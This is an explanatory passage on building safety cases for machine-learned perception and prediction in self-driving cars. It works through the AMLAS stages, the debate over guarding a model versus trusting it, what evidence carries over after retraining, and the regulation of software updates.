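| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Left-turn predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 m of it | Forecast a hidden pedestrian stepping out in time for the car to stop; a guard catches 99% of misses |
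| 2. Requirements | Average precision score of at least 0.90 in all listed weather and light | At most 5 misses in 100,000 encounters, with the forecast ready 13.3 m before the person's path |
| 3. Data | Images of every viable combination of conditions | Recorded encounters, including enough in which somebody stepped out |
| 4. Learning | Reasons for choosing the YOLO detector, with a log of the alternatives | Reasons for the choice of model, horizon and training loss |
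| 5. Verification | Difficult images that the developers have not used, plus a formal check for fog | 60,000 unused encounters without a miss |
| 6. Deployment | Tests repeated on the car's own computer | The same, with each forecast ready within 0.2 s, and a monitor for conditions outside the domain |

The hazard behind the claim about fog is that a car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. The first stage turns this hazard into the 95% requirement, and the second turns it into a score of 0.90 that the detector must reach in every listed level of fog, rain, glare and so on. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how accurately it locates the signs.

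For the third stage, the engineers need images of each viable combination of conditions. The example lists six features with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones. The engineers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also discover that the images come from Germany, so they remove signs that do not exist on British roads. After training, a verification tool adds more and more artificial fog to the test images. The score falls below 0.90 at a fog level of 0.5. If fog in normal operation stays below that level, the engineers can argue that the detector meets the requirement. They then repeat the tests on the car's computer, because it runs a compressed version of the model with less precise weights.

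An assessor can challenge each step, and some have weaknesses. The level of 0.5 comes from a mathematical model of fog, so somebody has to show how it relates to the fog a camera records on a real road. A detector that always misses the same one sign in 20 and always finds the rest would meet the 95% requirement on average, but the car would drive past the missed sign. These weaknesses are in an invented example, so they don't count against the method, and the written chain makes them fairly easy to find.

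The third stage is in one way easier for a predictor. The recording shows where pedestrians went, so nobody has to label their future positions by hand. But it shows only what happened after the action the car took, so the safety case needs other evidence, such as staged tests, for the actions it could have taken instead.

AMLAS also starts from the explicit assumption that engineers have identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to failures in that step. The York researchers tell users to combine AMLAS with guidance for complete systems because it does not cover this step. The method is intended mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction, which includes a pedestrian predictor but not a generative video model.

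Other researchers have tried the method on a learned emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the resulting safety case, which follows a process that calls for 34 pieces of evidence. Researchers have also applied the method to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These studies show that engineers can carry out the method, but not that products with such a safety case have fewer accidents.

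A bad safety case can also do harm by giving false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazards that destroyed it.

### Guard the model or trust it?

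A safety case can claim a lot for the learned component or almost nothing. Proponents of the dependability view prefer to claim almost nothing and rely on simpler guards, while proponents of the trustworthiness view count good data, testing and analysis as some evidence for trusting the component.

The best argument for the dependability view is that testing provides less assurance about a learned system than about a conventional program. If assessors have examined a conventional program thoroughly enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours of testing without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. For a new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are therefore enough to begin with, and each year of safe operation supports the next. Without that initial confidence, n hours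 without failure give only even odds of another n. Assessors cannot have that confidence in a learned perception system, because they know it makes errors. More testing can measure the error rate but cannot justify the tenfold prediction.

This view also has a precedent. Engineers have long had to use commercial software whose origins they could not check, so they surrounded it with parts they could check.

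The strongest reply is that a guard has to perceive the road too, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this often takes machine learning. The left-turn figures show how much depends on the learned part. If the safety case takes no credit for the predictor, a guard that catches 99% of hidden pedestrians leaves

20 × (1/1,000) × (1/100) = 2 × 10⁻⁴

harmful events per hour, which is 20,000 times the target. Somebody has to justify confidence in the predictor or build a far better guard.

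The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, largely because ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Under the trustworthiness view, developers can correct this by dividing the operating domain into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each according to the possible harm, and collecting data until the model meets every target. A separate team then checks the result with its own data. This would provide much better evidence than a high average score. The evidence is weakest for new situations, because it depends on the training data varying in every way that matters, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this before deployment.

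The two sides disagree more about how much credit to give each part than about whether to use guards. Suppose engineers improve the left-turn guard until it misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, independently of the predictor. The predictor may then miss 5 in 1,000 and still meet the target, which, by the rule of three, testers could show with 600 encounters instead of 60,000. If the better guard is a simple rule that engineers can analyse, such as slowing down whenever part of the crossing is hidden, this greatly reduces the testing needed. If it is another neural network, they need about 30,000 tests of the guard on cases that the predictor misses, which cancels most of the reduction.

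For open roads, the dependability view seems right about where the strongest evidence has to come from, but that evidence will not cover everything, as the trustworthiness view holds. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, who verify autonomous systems, call the assurance of such systems unresolved, despite a decade of standards work.

### What a retrained model can inherit

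Regulators generally accept old evidence after a change if the developer can show that the change does not affect that evidence. With conventional software, engineers trace which parts of the program a change could influence and repeat the tests for those parts. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so developers cannot identify any part of the model as unaffected, although evidence about things outside the model is easier to reuse.

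| Evidence | After retraining for the same purpose |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Keep, unless experience has revealed a new hazard |
| Records of the old training data | Keep, and add records for the new data |
| Test results and proofs about the model | Produce again |
| Calibration and alarm thresholds | Produce again |
| Tests of an unchanged guard on its own | Keep, if the guard does not use the model |
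| Share of the model's misses that the guard catches | Measure again |
| Speed and behaviour on the car's computer | Test again, even if the hardware is the same |

Retraining the predictor can change the guard's catch rate, which is easy to overlook. A guard may catch 99% of the old predictor's misses because most of them involved pedestrians in dark clothing, whom radar detects easily. If retraining fixes that weakness, the remaining misses may mostly be people behind vans, whom the radar cannot detect either. The new predictor would miss fewer pedestrians, but the guard would catch a smaller share of those misses than the 99% claimed in the safety case.

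Even the hazard analysis may need to change. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. When it was used in clinics, it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that nobody had identified during design. Retraining the model against the original requirements would not have addressed this. Under AMLAS, engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update, and they return to the first stage when they discover a new hazard like this one.

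UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a system for managing software updates and to determine whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party adopted amendments to the provisions on updates. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Under both this rule and the FDA's plans, the regulator can approve the method of retraining and testing in advance, but the developer still has to produce test results for each new version.

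Passing a test becomes weaker evidence of safety when a company reuses the test on many versions of a system. A company may keep 60,000 recorded encounters with hidden pedestrians and require every new version to pass without a miss. A version that misses exactly 5 in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developers will also learn from each failure which encounters are difficult and train for those, perhaps unintentionally. An independent team therefore has to hold back encounters the developers have never used, limit the number of attempts, and keep collecting new encounters.
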